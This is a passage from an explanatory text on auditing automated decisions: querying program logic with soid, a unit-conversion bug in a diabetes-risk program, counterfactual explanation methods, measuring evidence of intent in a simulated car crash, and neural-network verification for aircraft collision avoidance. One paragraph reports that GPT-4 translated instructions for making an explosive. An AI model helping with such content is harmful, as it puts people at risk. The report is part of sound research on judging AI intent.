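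A person must still choose all the questions that soid answers. Lawyers for an injured driver would ask about wide families of cases, in which a damning one is likely to turn up, while the manufacturer's lawyers would prefer narrow families around the facts that suit them. Both sides could get correct answers. In an adversarial trial, each side can question the other's witness, but this remedy works only if both sides have access to the code and can afford to use it.

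### What came after

The main follow-up is the tool paper, which turns the method into a Python library and a command-line program. The team has published the code for both, as well as for the graphical interface. The first author, Judson, has a publication list that runs into 2025 and includes no later paper on soid.

In his thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), soid co-author Filip Cano generates counterfactual scenarios close to the real one until they give enough evidence about intent or reach a set limit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses an SMT solver to check whether the reasons an agency gives for a welfare decision are consistent with the statute. If they are not, the system returns an unsatisfiable core that identifies the conflicting provisions. Because it checks the stated reasons and not the code that made the decision, a correct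 decision can still fail the check. There is no sign that this framework builds on soid.

For cars with neural networks, some researchers no longer try to translate the program. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues treat the driving system as a black box. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains a crash by finding a minimal set of obstacles that still produces it when the others are removed.

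## A health-risk program with the wrong units: explaining the whole program

Judson and colleagues also tried soid on a medical program that classifies people as at high or low risk of diabetes. The program computes a person's body-mass index from their measurements, as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. It then passes the index and other values to a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of threshold tests. The team trained the tree on a well-known set of health records of women of Pima heritage. The tree works correctly, and the only fault in the code around it is that it expects kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches.

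Suppose a woman weighs 250 lb and is 70 inches tall. The program divides 250 by 70² and gets an index of 0.051, far below that of any living person, so the tree sends her down the branch for thin people. In metric units she weighs 113.4 kg and is 1.778 m tall, which gives an index of 35.9, well above 30, the usual threshold for obesity. In the team's example, the logged weight was 249.973, and the program reported a low risk instead of a high one.

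### What the two queries establish

The first query checked whether the program returns "low risk" on the logged inputs. soid confirmed this in 0.8 seconds, along a single path through the code. The second query removed the constraint on weight, kept the other inputs fixed, and checked whether any weight would have led to "high risk". soid found such a weight in 4.0 seconds, with two paths, even though the formula contained division and exponentiation of floating-point numbers.

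The second query doesn't show that the missing conversion caused the wrong answer. Suppose the same program included the conversion and correctly put a slim woman at low risk. If the tree uses her index at all, some higher weight may well move her to high risk too. The "yes" therefore shows only that weight can affect the decision, and we might expect that answer with or without the bug.

Even that claim is weaker than it sounds, because the query allowed any number as a weight. If the tree switches to high risk at an index of 30, the faulty program reaches that index for someone 70 inches tall only at 147,000 lb, or about 67 tonnes. A floating-point variable can also hold infinity or the special value "not a number", unless the investigator rules these out. With the weight limited to between 80 and 600 lb, the computed index could never exceed 0.13, and the solver would have returned "no".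 That answer would have been the better clue, because a diabetes program in which no adult's weight makes any difference is clearly wrong.

The investigator can convert the logged values to kilograms and metres by hand and ask what the program would have done with 113.4 and 1.778. If it returns "high risk", the change of units alone changed the woman's result, which settles her case. To show that the fault is general, the investigator needs a specification that, for every weight $w$ in pounds and height $h$ in inches within human limits, the computed index must equal $703\,w/h^2$, up to rounding. The solver would find a counterexample immediately. soid can check the index because it accepts conditions on a program's internal values as well as on its output.

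Both tests require someone to suspect the units already. An investigator who doesn't could start from the fact that hardly any living adult has an index below 10, and have the solver search for a person between 80 and 600 lb and between 50 and 80 inches whose computed index is above 10. The solver would prove that no such person exists, since the largest possible value is 600/50², or 0.24. Finding this bug doesn't require a solver, though. A line of code that rejects heights above 3 metres would have caught it, as would anyone who saw 0.051 in a log.

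### Counterfactuals from the learned model alone

Judson and colleagues contrast soid with methods that analyse only the learned model. Their main example is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed telling people which small change to their data would have changed an automated decision. Wachter and colleagues used the same Pima records, with a small neural network that gives a risk score between 0 and 1. The explanation for one woman was that her score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3.

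To find such a change, Wachter and colleagues keep the network fixed and adjust the person's data $x$ into new data $x'$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f$ is the network's score, $y'$ the target score, and $d$ the distance between the old data and the new. The method raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$. The search moves step by step in whichever direction reduces the sum, so it can get stuck where every small step increases the sum even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The method therefore starts the search from several random points and keeps the best result, which may still not be the nearest counterfactual.

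The result also depends heavily on how the researchers measure distance. In a second experiment, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. With plain squared distance, the search gave race, coded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added relatively little to the distance. The researchers then divided each change by the typical spread of that feature and added up the results without squaring them. With this measure, the same student needed only to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

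Judson and colleagues are right that the tree contains no error, but this method might still reveal the effect of the unit error. If the explanation were that an index of 30 would have meant high risk, a patient who knows that hers is 36 would see that the program had the wrong data. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals as a way for people to check their data for mistakes. However, the explanation might mention blood glucose instead, and even one that mentioned the index would not locate the fault in the code.

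### Nearest counterfactuals with a guarantee

A solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, do this with a method called MACE. They write the classifier as a formula, then add constraints that the decision must differ and that the new data must lie within a distance $\delta$ of the old. For a numerical feature, distance is the change divided by the feature's range. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. The user chooses whether to count the changed features, average the changes, take the largest change, or combine these measures. The resulting distance always lies between 0 and 1.

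MACE then narrows down $\delta$ by repeated halving. Suppose the nearest counterfactual is at distance 0.3. The solver finds one within 0.5, proves that there is none within 0.25, and then finds one within 0.375 and one within 0.3125. After these four calls, the nearest must lie between 0.25 and 0.3125. Ten calls narrow the distance to within a thousandth. The unsatisfiable answers prove the lower bound, which a search by small steps cannot do.

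The nearest change may still be useless to the person. For a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on census data, the nearest counterfactual required a different age for 13 to 84 percent of people, depending on the distance measure. Some would have had to become younger. Karimi and colleagues exclude such advice with plausibility constraints, such as requiring age to stay the same or only increase. When they fixed age for the people affected, the distance to the nearest counterfactual rose by 9 percent when measured by the number of changed features, and doubled when measured by the average change. The constraint makes the advice more realistic and shows how much the forest relies on age.

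Across two datasets about loans and one about pretrial bail, MACE always found a counterfactual. Its counterfactuals were on average 70, 75 and 21 percent closer than those of the methods it was compared with, which did not include Wachter's. MACE mostly took between a few seconds and about a minute on trees and forests, but far longer on neural networks with just two layers of ten neurons. The text gives a maximum of three hours for these networks, but the table of run times lists an average of 44,470 seconds, more than twelve hours, for one combination of dataset and distance.

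Newer methods have largely removed this obstacle for small systems. In 2020, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced the SMT solver with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both whole and fractional numbers, and reported run times for neural networks comparable to gradient-based search. For tree ensembles, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared four exact methods in 1,690 configurations, each ranked by total time and by solver time alone. MACE came first in one of the 3,380 rankings. Their own method, based on constraint programming, took a median of 1 to 12 seconds per dataset on forests of 100 trees. They also note that methods without a guarantee can recommend changes more than ten times larger than necessary, and that this error can vary between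 applicants, so some get good advice while others are told to change more than they need to.

Khouna and colleagues treat plausibility more strictly than MACE does. A profile can have a possible value for every feature and still be a combination that hardly anyone has, so they add a second set of trees that detects outliers. This raised the share of nearest counterfactuals that were plausible from between 18 and 96 percent, depending on the dataset, to 100 percent, but it also raised the median time to between 9 and 43 seconds. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a faster option, an index computed in advance that returns optimal counterfactuals within milliseconds.

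Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, compared Wachter's method with a solver-based one on 3,755 predictions by small neural networks. Wachter's method found a valid counterfactual for 89 percent of them and changed 20 features on average. The solver-based method always found one and changed two features. The comparison somewhat favours the solver-based method, because it looks for a minimal set of features to change, however large each change is, while Wachter's minimises the total change. DiCE, another method without a guarantee, also succeeded every time and changed only slightly more features than the solver-based method.

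The solver's main advantage in that study is that its guarantee covers more than one point. Its explanations have the form "change this, keep those fixed, and the decision will differ whatever happens to the rest", which is useful to someone whose other circumstances may shift while they follow the advice. On the neural networks, however, an average of about 20 features had to stay fixed, in datasets with 7 to 60, so often few others were free to vary. Ignatiev and colleagues also found that the nearest counterfactual is rarely unique, so someone has to choose which one to show the applicant. When they measured distance in tree ensembles by the number of changed features, half of the predictions for which they could list every nearest counterfactual had 19 or more, and one had 17,697.

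### Where the system ends

For the woman who weighs 250 lb, a solver could prove that the smallest change leading to "high risk" is an increase of 30 in her body-mass index. This could be true of the tree and still not help her. An engineer can also include the lines that compute the index, since MACE can translate any program made of assignments, conditions and bounded loops. The engineer still has to decide what counts as part of the system, and that decision determines which faults a check can find.

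| What the formula covers | What it receives | What a check can find |
|---|---|---|
| The tree | an index of 0.051 | no fault, since the tree handles this index correctly |
| The tree and the code around it | 250 and 70 | an impossible index, if someone has stated which values are possible |
| Also the form or device that supplies the numbers | 250 lb and 70 in | the mismatch in units |
| Also the clinician who reads the result | a patient | whether the error changed her treatment |

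Analysing the whole program gets an investigator only as far as the second row. The code stores 250 without a unit. The unit, pounds, is recorded on a form or in a device's settings, or is known only from the staff's habits. The investigator has to find the unit and add it to the formula as an assumption. Until then, the company that trained the tree and the hospital that designed the form could each prove its own part correct. To catch the error beforehand, each would have to write down what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and someone would have to compare the two documents.

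The formula can account for ordinary measurement error in a sensor. If a scale is accurate to within 2 kg, the investigator can let the true weight vary by up to 2 kg from the logged value and check whether the decision could have been different. This does not cover a scale set to the wrong unit. There is usually no formula for how people will act. A clinician who reads "low risk" may look at the patient and order a test anyway, or may trust the program and send her home. To find out which, the investigator has to ask the clinician or study how clinicians use the program.

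## A pedestrian struck in simulation: measuring evidence of intent

An investigator can estimate how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, even though no one can write an exact formula for what the pedestrian will do. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) uses such estimates to analyse a simulated crash. A car drives towards a crosswalk on a partly slippery road. A parked truck blocks its view of a pedestrian, who starts to cross, and the car hits them. The team, most of whom also worked on soid, wanted to measure how strongly the car's behaviour suggests that it was trying to hit the pedestrian. As with soid, they judge only the car's conduct and make no claim about a mind. Cano Córdoba developed the method further in his thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*.

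soid covers what a program would have decided, but not what would have happened next. To answer a question about outcomes, the investigator has to encode the world around the program as well.

### Encoding the street

The encoding is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting in a world with chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Here the policy represents the car's behavior, and everything else, including the pedestrian's behavior, is modeled as chance.

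Each state of the model records the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, and conditions that stay fixed during the crash, such as how slippery the road is. Positions are in whole metres, on a street 60 metres long, and the car's speed is a whole number from 0 to 5 metres per second. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. On a dry road, braking reduces its speed by 1 or 2 metres per second, at random. On the slippery stretch, braking may have no effect. At each step the pedestrian stays still or moves one metre, at random, but tends to use the crosswalk and keep clear of the car. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions.

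Someone has to supply the probabilities, and another chapter of *Towards Responsible AI*, about a car that parks itself, shows one way to get them. Cano ran a detailed simulation of a particular vehicle 100 times for each combination of pedal setting and speed range, then used the frequency of each change in speed as its probability. The chapter models pedestrians much more crudely, with adults who move at a jogging pace on average and can reverse direction at every step.

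That model served a safety system that overrides dangerous commands, where a designer can reasonably err on the side of caution. An inquiry into intent has no such safe choice, because an error in either direction can distort its finding. If the simulated pedestrian is too erratic, the car appears to have had little control over the outcome, which protects a guilty car. If the pedestrian is too predictable, an innocent car appears to have had more control than it did.

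### Agency and the intention quotient

For a state $s$, let $P_{\max}(s)$ be the highest probability of an eventual collision that any policy can achieve from there, and $P_{\min}(s)$ the lowest. Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability under the car's own policy, $\pi$. The scope of agency is the gap between the two extremes:

$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)$$

The intention quotient is the position of the car's own probability within that gap:

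$$\rho(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

A quotient of 1 means that no policy could make a collision more likely, and 0 means that none could make it less likely. If the agency is zero, the car's choices don't affect the chance of a collision and the quotient is undefined. An agent that wanted a collision and knew the world perfectly would always score 1. According to Cano, a real agent that wanted a collision might score less because its training stopped early, it had other goals to balance, or it trained in a slightly different world.

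Unlike a SAT or SMT solver, a probabilistic model checker returns a number. It computes these probabilities by working backwards from the collision. For example, in a model with two decisions, a pedestrian stands at the kerb and an approaching car can brake or drive on.

| Situation | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb | drive on | 50% chance that they step in front of the car |
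| Pedestrian at the kerb | brake | 10% chance that they step in front of the car |
| Pedestrian in the road | drive on | 90% chance of a collision |
| Pedestrian in the road | brake | 20% chance of a collision |

In all other cases, the car gets past safely. Once the pedestrian is in the road, $P_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $P_{\min}$ is 0.2, so the agency is 0.7. At the kerb, $P_{\max}$ is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and $P_{\min}$ is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, so the agency is 0.43. For a car that drives on at the kerb but brakes for a pedestrian in the road, the probabilities are 0.10 at the kerb and 0.2 in the road, which give quotients of 0.19 and 0.

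To judge a whole trace, meaning the sequence of states that led to the crash, the method averages the agency over the states. It also averages the quotients, weighting each by the agency at that state, so that moments when the car could do little count for little. The weights cancel the denominators:

$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{s \in \tau} \left(P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)\right)}{\sum_{s \in \tau} \left(P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)\right)}$$

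The car above scores $0.08 / 1.13$, or 0.07. A car that brakes at the kerb and then drives on towards a pedestrian in the road scores 0.68. In a larger model, the checker repeats the backward calculation until the values settle, which generally takes less than a second on the simulated street. The work grows polynomially with the number of states, but each extra variable multiplies the number of states.

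### From the crash to a verdict

Cano Córdoba and colleagues set three thresholds. If the agency is at least 0.5, the method reports evidence of intent when the quotient is at least 0.75 and evidence of non-intentional behaviour when the quotient is at most 0.25. Anything else counts as too little evidence.

The crash had a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of 0.18, so the trace alone was not enough to judge intent. Multiplying the two gives about 0.13. This means that, averaged over the states of the trace, the car was 13 percentage points more likely to hit the pedestrian than it would have been under the most careful policy, compared with 18 points under the most dangerous policy. The ice-like surface and the truck left even an excellent driver little chance to change the outcome.

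The method then generates counterfactual scenarios. It keeps the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same and changes the conditions: where the slippery stretch begins and ends, how slippery it is, how readily the pedestrian steps in front of a car, and whether the truck is there. It adds five scenarios at a time, drawn at random from set ranges, until the averages cross the thresholds or it reaches a limit.

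| Scenarios, including the crash | Intention quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 scenarios and about five minutes, the method reported evidence of intent. The quotient had risen only a little, and the verdict changed mainly because the new scenarios included drier roads and clear views, where a driver could have avoided the pedestrian but this car's policy still made a collision likely. However, agency must have averaged about 0.36 in the first five added scenarios and about 0.57 in the next fifteen, a larger difference than uniform random sampling should produce.

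Each step of a counterfactual trace only has to be possible under *some* action, so the traces also don't predict what the car would have done. Without the truck, the car might have braked early and never reached the positions where the method evaluates it.

Cano knew in advance what the verdict should be, because he built both the trace and the car by hand. According to a footnote in *Towards Responsible AI*, the car is programmed to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it can. Cano also built a reckless car that ignores the pedestrian and a cautious one. When all three were compared, the first, malicious car ended with a quotient of 0.86, the reckless one with 0.53 and the cautious one with 0.14. After 100 scenarios, there was still no verdict on the reckless car. The ranking is correct, but Cano knew the measure when he programmed all three cars. He suggests a stronger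 test, comparing the scores with people's impressions of what different cars intend.

The definition of a collision seems to contain a slip. Both texts count a pedestrian as hit if the pedestrian is within 5 metres of the car along the street *or* across it, which would include someone 40 metres ahead in the same lane. The car could hardly influence the outcome under that definition, so the high agency in many scenarios suggests that the software uses "and". Even with "and", a "collision" includes a near miss of several metres.

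### Thresholds and comparison policies

Cano calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". The crash alone would have been enough for a finding of intent if the thresholds had been 0.7 for the quotient and 0.15 for the agency, while the method might never have reached that finding with an agency threshold of 0.6. He says the thresholds should suit the standard of proof, which is stricter in a criminal trial than in a civil one, and that all parties should ideally agree on them beforehand.

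Agreement would prevent anyone from choosing thresholds to fit the result, but a quotient of 0.75 still doesn't mean that intent is 75 percent likely. A standard of proof concerns how sure the court is, and to judge that, the court would need to know how often a car with no such aim scores as high. In the two-decision example, a driver that tosses a coin each time scores 0.44. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a measure designed with accidental success in mind. Its baseline consists of the most random policy for each level of success at a goal, instead of the best and worst policies.

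The investigator also chooses which policies to compare the car with. Some must be excluded, because a car that never moves hits nobody and would make every ordinary driver look dangerous. The team therefore excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Excluding such careful policies favours the car, because it raises $P_{\min}$, which lowers the agency and usually the quotient. Excluding the most dangerous policies lowers $P_{\max}$ and raises the quotient.

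### When a bad driver looks like a malicious one

In the two-decision example, a car that never notices pedestrians drives on both times and scores 1, because the model contains no more reliable way to hit someone. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish this car from a malicious one. Suppose we add a third action at the kerb, creeping forward until the pedestrian steps out, which works 90 percent of the time. $P_{\max}$ at the kerb rises to 0.81, and the oblivious car's quotient falls to 0.76. Whether an incompetent car looks malicious therefore depends partly on how many ways of deliberately hitting someone the modeller has included.

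Cano replies that recklessness should produce a middling quotient, especially in the counterfactual scenarios. A malicious driver would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, while a reckless one wouldn't care. His reckless car did score 0.53, but his argument depends on a model in which waiting helps the malicious driver.

Cano concedes a harder case, in which a car's camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80, so the car accelerates to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30. The method would report evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to obey the limit. Cano argues that the fault is systematic and that, for other road users, the behaviour is the same as deliberate speeding. This is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a weaker answer about accountability, because the 2023 paper was meant to separate intentional harm from negligent design, and this car is a case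 of negligent design. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that intent depends on what an agent believes, which can't be read from its policy, so they claim to find only evidence of intentional behaviour.

A harm can also be a side effect of pursuing some other aim. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. His quotient for destroying the car could be close to 1. Ward and colleagues instead test whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Bob would still light the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed, so he didn't intend to destroy it. He did intend to collect the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway.

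They apply a version of this test to an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. On the original levels, its quotient for getting the coin would presumably have been high. Counterfactual scenarios could have corrected that misleading result, but only if someone had thought to include one in which the coin was moved.

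The rival test also raises false alarms. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that a naive reading of the test implies GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. The test also requires a system that can accept as input that an outcome is guaranteed, and a car's program may have no such input.

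### Code and logs, or a model of the world

Judson and colleagues note that the intention method requires "stronger modeling assumptions" than soid. With soid, the investigator needs the program and an authentic log, and the two sides can then dispute mainly the choice of scenarios. With the intention method, they can also dispute every probability in the model, the comparison policies and the thresholds. If the model is wrong, the checker still computes exact probabilities, but they don't describe the street under investigation. Cano Córdoba and colleagues hope that realistic simulators and digital twins (detailed simulations of particular machines) will supply better models.

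In return, the method covers a whole series of decisions and their likely consequences, and its results can be a matter of degree. The definitions also extend to policies that make random choices, which soid cannot handle. The investigator doesn't strictly need the code, only the action the system takes in each relevant state. For a neural network, an engineer could in principle find these actions by converting every state into the camera images or other readings the network expects, then running the network on them. With a large model this would take too many runs, and the team leaves a more efficient translation to future work.

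Neither method replaces the other. In the misread speed limit case, an investigator with the code and the log could use soid to check whether the car would have kept to 30 if it had read the sign as 30. If so, that would suggest the camera was at fault, even if the quotient was high.

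## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

soid cannot handle deep neural networks, and the intention method would have to run them on every state it considers. Other researchers have built solvers specifically for neural networks. Their usual test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn away from an intruder. A prototype of it uses small neural networks. When Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks, some proofs took hours and a few runs never finished. The best tools of 2026 answer the same questions in seconds.

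### From a table to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process similar to the one for the pedestrian, but with imperfect observations. They then computed the best advisory for each situation. For the unmanned version, they stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

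Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder ($\rho$), the direction to the intruder ($\theta$), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own ($\psi$), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which network is used. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Each network has six layers between its inputs and scores, with 300 units in total and about 13,000 weights.

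Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a network could give a dangerous advisory between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that cover whole ranges of these inputs.

### Two properties in words and symbols

Their third property is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not report "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, "directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft" becomes

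$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960.$$

The claim is that, for every input in this region, at least one other score is lower than $y_{\text{clear}}$, the score for "clear of conflict". To prove it, the solver must show that no input in this region makes $y_{\text{clear}}$ less than or equal to all four other scores.

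The eighth property concerns an aircraft whose last advisory was a weak left turn and which will keep its vertical separation for another 100 seconds. The intruder is behind it to the right and flying in roughly the same direction. The network should either report "clear of conflict" or continue the weak left turn:

$$\min(y_{\text{clear}}, y_{\text{weak left}}) \le \min(y_{\text{weak right}}, y_{\text{strong left}}, y_{\text{strong right}})$$

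for every input with $0 \le \rho \le 60{,}760$, $-\pi \le \theta \le -0.75\pi$, $|\psi| \le 0.1$ and both speeds between 600 and 1,200.

### How the cases multiply

Each unit in the network first computes a weighted sum $x$ of the values in the layer before it. It then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

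$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

Weighted sums are easy for a solver because fast methods exist for linear constraints. ReLU is not linear, but it has two linear pieces: if $x \ge 0$, the output is $x$, and if $x < 0$, the output is 0. An SMT solver can encode this as an "if-then-else" and try both cases. Once the solver has picked a case for every unit, the network is linear and the question is easy to answer. With 300 units, however, there are as many combinations of cases as there are assignments to 300 Boolean letters.

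A network with two units shows both the problem and the way out. Let $a$ and $b$ be inputs between 0 and 1, and let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The simplest way to find an upper bound on $y$ is to track the range of each quantity separately. Both $a-b$ and $b-a$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns at most 1, and therefore $y \le 2$. This bound is correct but too loose, because it ignores the fact that $a-b$ and $b-a$ cannot both be positive. The solver can use this fact by splitting on the sign of $a-b$. When $a \ge b$, the second unit returns 0 and $y = a-b \le 1$. When $a < b$, the first unit returns 0 and $y = b-a \le 1$. So $y$ never exceeds 1, and the solver proves this with two cases instead of the four that two units could have required.

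In a large network, the solver hopes that a few splits will settle most of the other units too. It cannot count on this, because Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. In the braking rule, for example, one clause was $B \lor \lnot O \lor \lnot F$. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can compute whether this clause holds:

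$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (B + (1-O) + (1-F))\big)$$

The result for each clause is 0 if all three parts are false, and 1 if at least one is true. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the sum can reach $n$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A few extra units force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

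### The 2017 results

Katz and colleagues tested general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, two other SMT solvers solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. The team's own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, seven of them in less than ten seconds.

Reluplex puts off splitting for as long as it can. It keeps two variables for each unit, one for its input sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the unit would compute from that sum. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then corrects the units whose two variables don't match. A correction can break a linear constraint, which Reluplex then repairs. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. Meanwhile, it narrows the range of each sum,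 and if a sum can only be positive or only negative, its unit needs no split. The team often had to split only about a tenth of the units.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
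| 3. With an intruder approaching head-on, the network does not report "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 8 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. After a weak left turn, the network continues it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the team said that retraining would address it. The 35 failures of property 2 arose because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable and that the fault therefore lay in the specification rather than the networks.

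Writing such properties takes knowledge of aviation, but local robustness can be stated without it, which is one reason it is such a popular property to check. A network is locally robust at an input if no change of at most $\delta$ to each of its values alters the advisory. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one network. At one of them, Reluplex found a change within 0.05 that altered the advisory, but proved that none exists within 0.025. At another, it took 6 seconds to prove robustness for $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours for $\delta = 0.1$, because more units can switch between their two cases in a larger region. A proof of local robustness shows only that the advisory stays the same nearby, so if the original advisory is wrong, the network gives the same wrong advisory throughout the region. The taxiing-aircraft case will use many such checks to build explanations.

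### Bounds first, cases second

Today's best tools start with something closer to the "too loose" method above, but they track more than the range of each quantity. When $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$. Applied to both units of the small network, this gives

$$y \le \frac{(a-b)+1}{2} + \frac{(b-a)+1}{2} = 1.$$

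The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any split. Bound propagation carries such linear bounds from layer to layer. It mostly involves multiplying large matrices, which graphics processors do very fast.

In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the real function add up, and the final bound may be too loose to prove the property. The tool then uses branch and bound. It splits the problem, either by fixing the case of one unit or by halving the range of an input, and recomputes the bounds for each part. It drops the parts where the bounds now prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. In parallel, most tools search for a counterexample directly, in small steps towards a violation.

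α,β-CROWN, developed by a team centred on the University of Illinois, works in this way. The α stands for adjustable slopes of the lines, which the tool tunes to get the tightest bounds. The β stands for a technique that feeds the decisions made at each split back into the bounds.

This search resembles the loop between a SAT solver and a theory solver, in which one program guesses cases and another checks whether a solution could still exist. Reluplex is itself an SMT solver, with ReLU added to the theory of linear arithmetic. It checks one case at a time exactly, while bound propagation computes approximate bounds for thousands of cases at once. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, learns new clauses from failed guesses, as a SAT solver does, and also uses approximations of the network to rule out cases.

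### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The tools read properties written in a common language, VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Several organisers entered their own tools, but the organisers ran all tools on rented hardware of equal cost and published the results and scoring scripts.

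α,β-CROWN came first and solved 94 percent of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before against six other tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Second place went to a newcomer, vibecheck, which solved 92 percent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, came third with 79 percent.

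| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers (small image classifiers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some properties of the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units in the same case. The transformers are far smaller, but they contain functions that don't break down into two straight pieces, and the organisers of that benchmark had removed the easy instances. Another benchmark consists of image classifiers trained so that tools can prove them robust. Its designer included properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and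 α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances in the competition.

#### What a wrong answer costs

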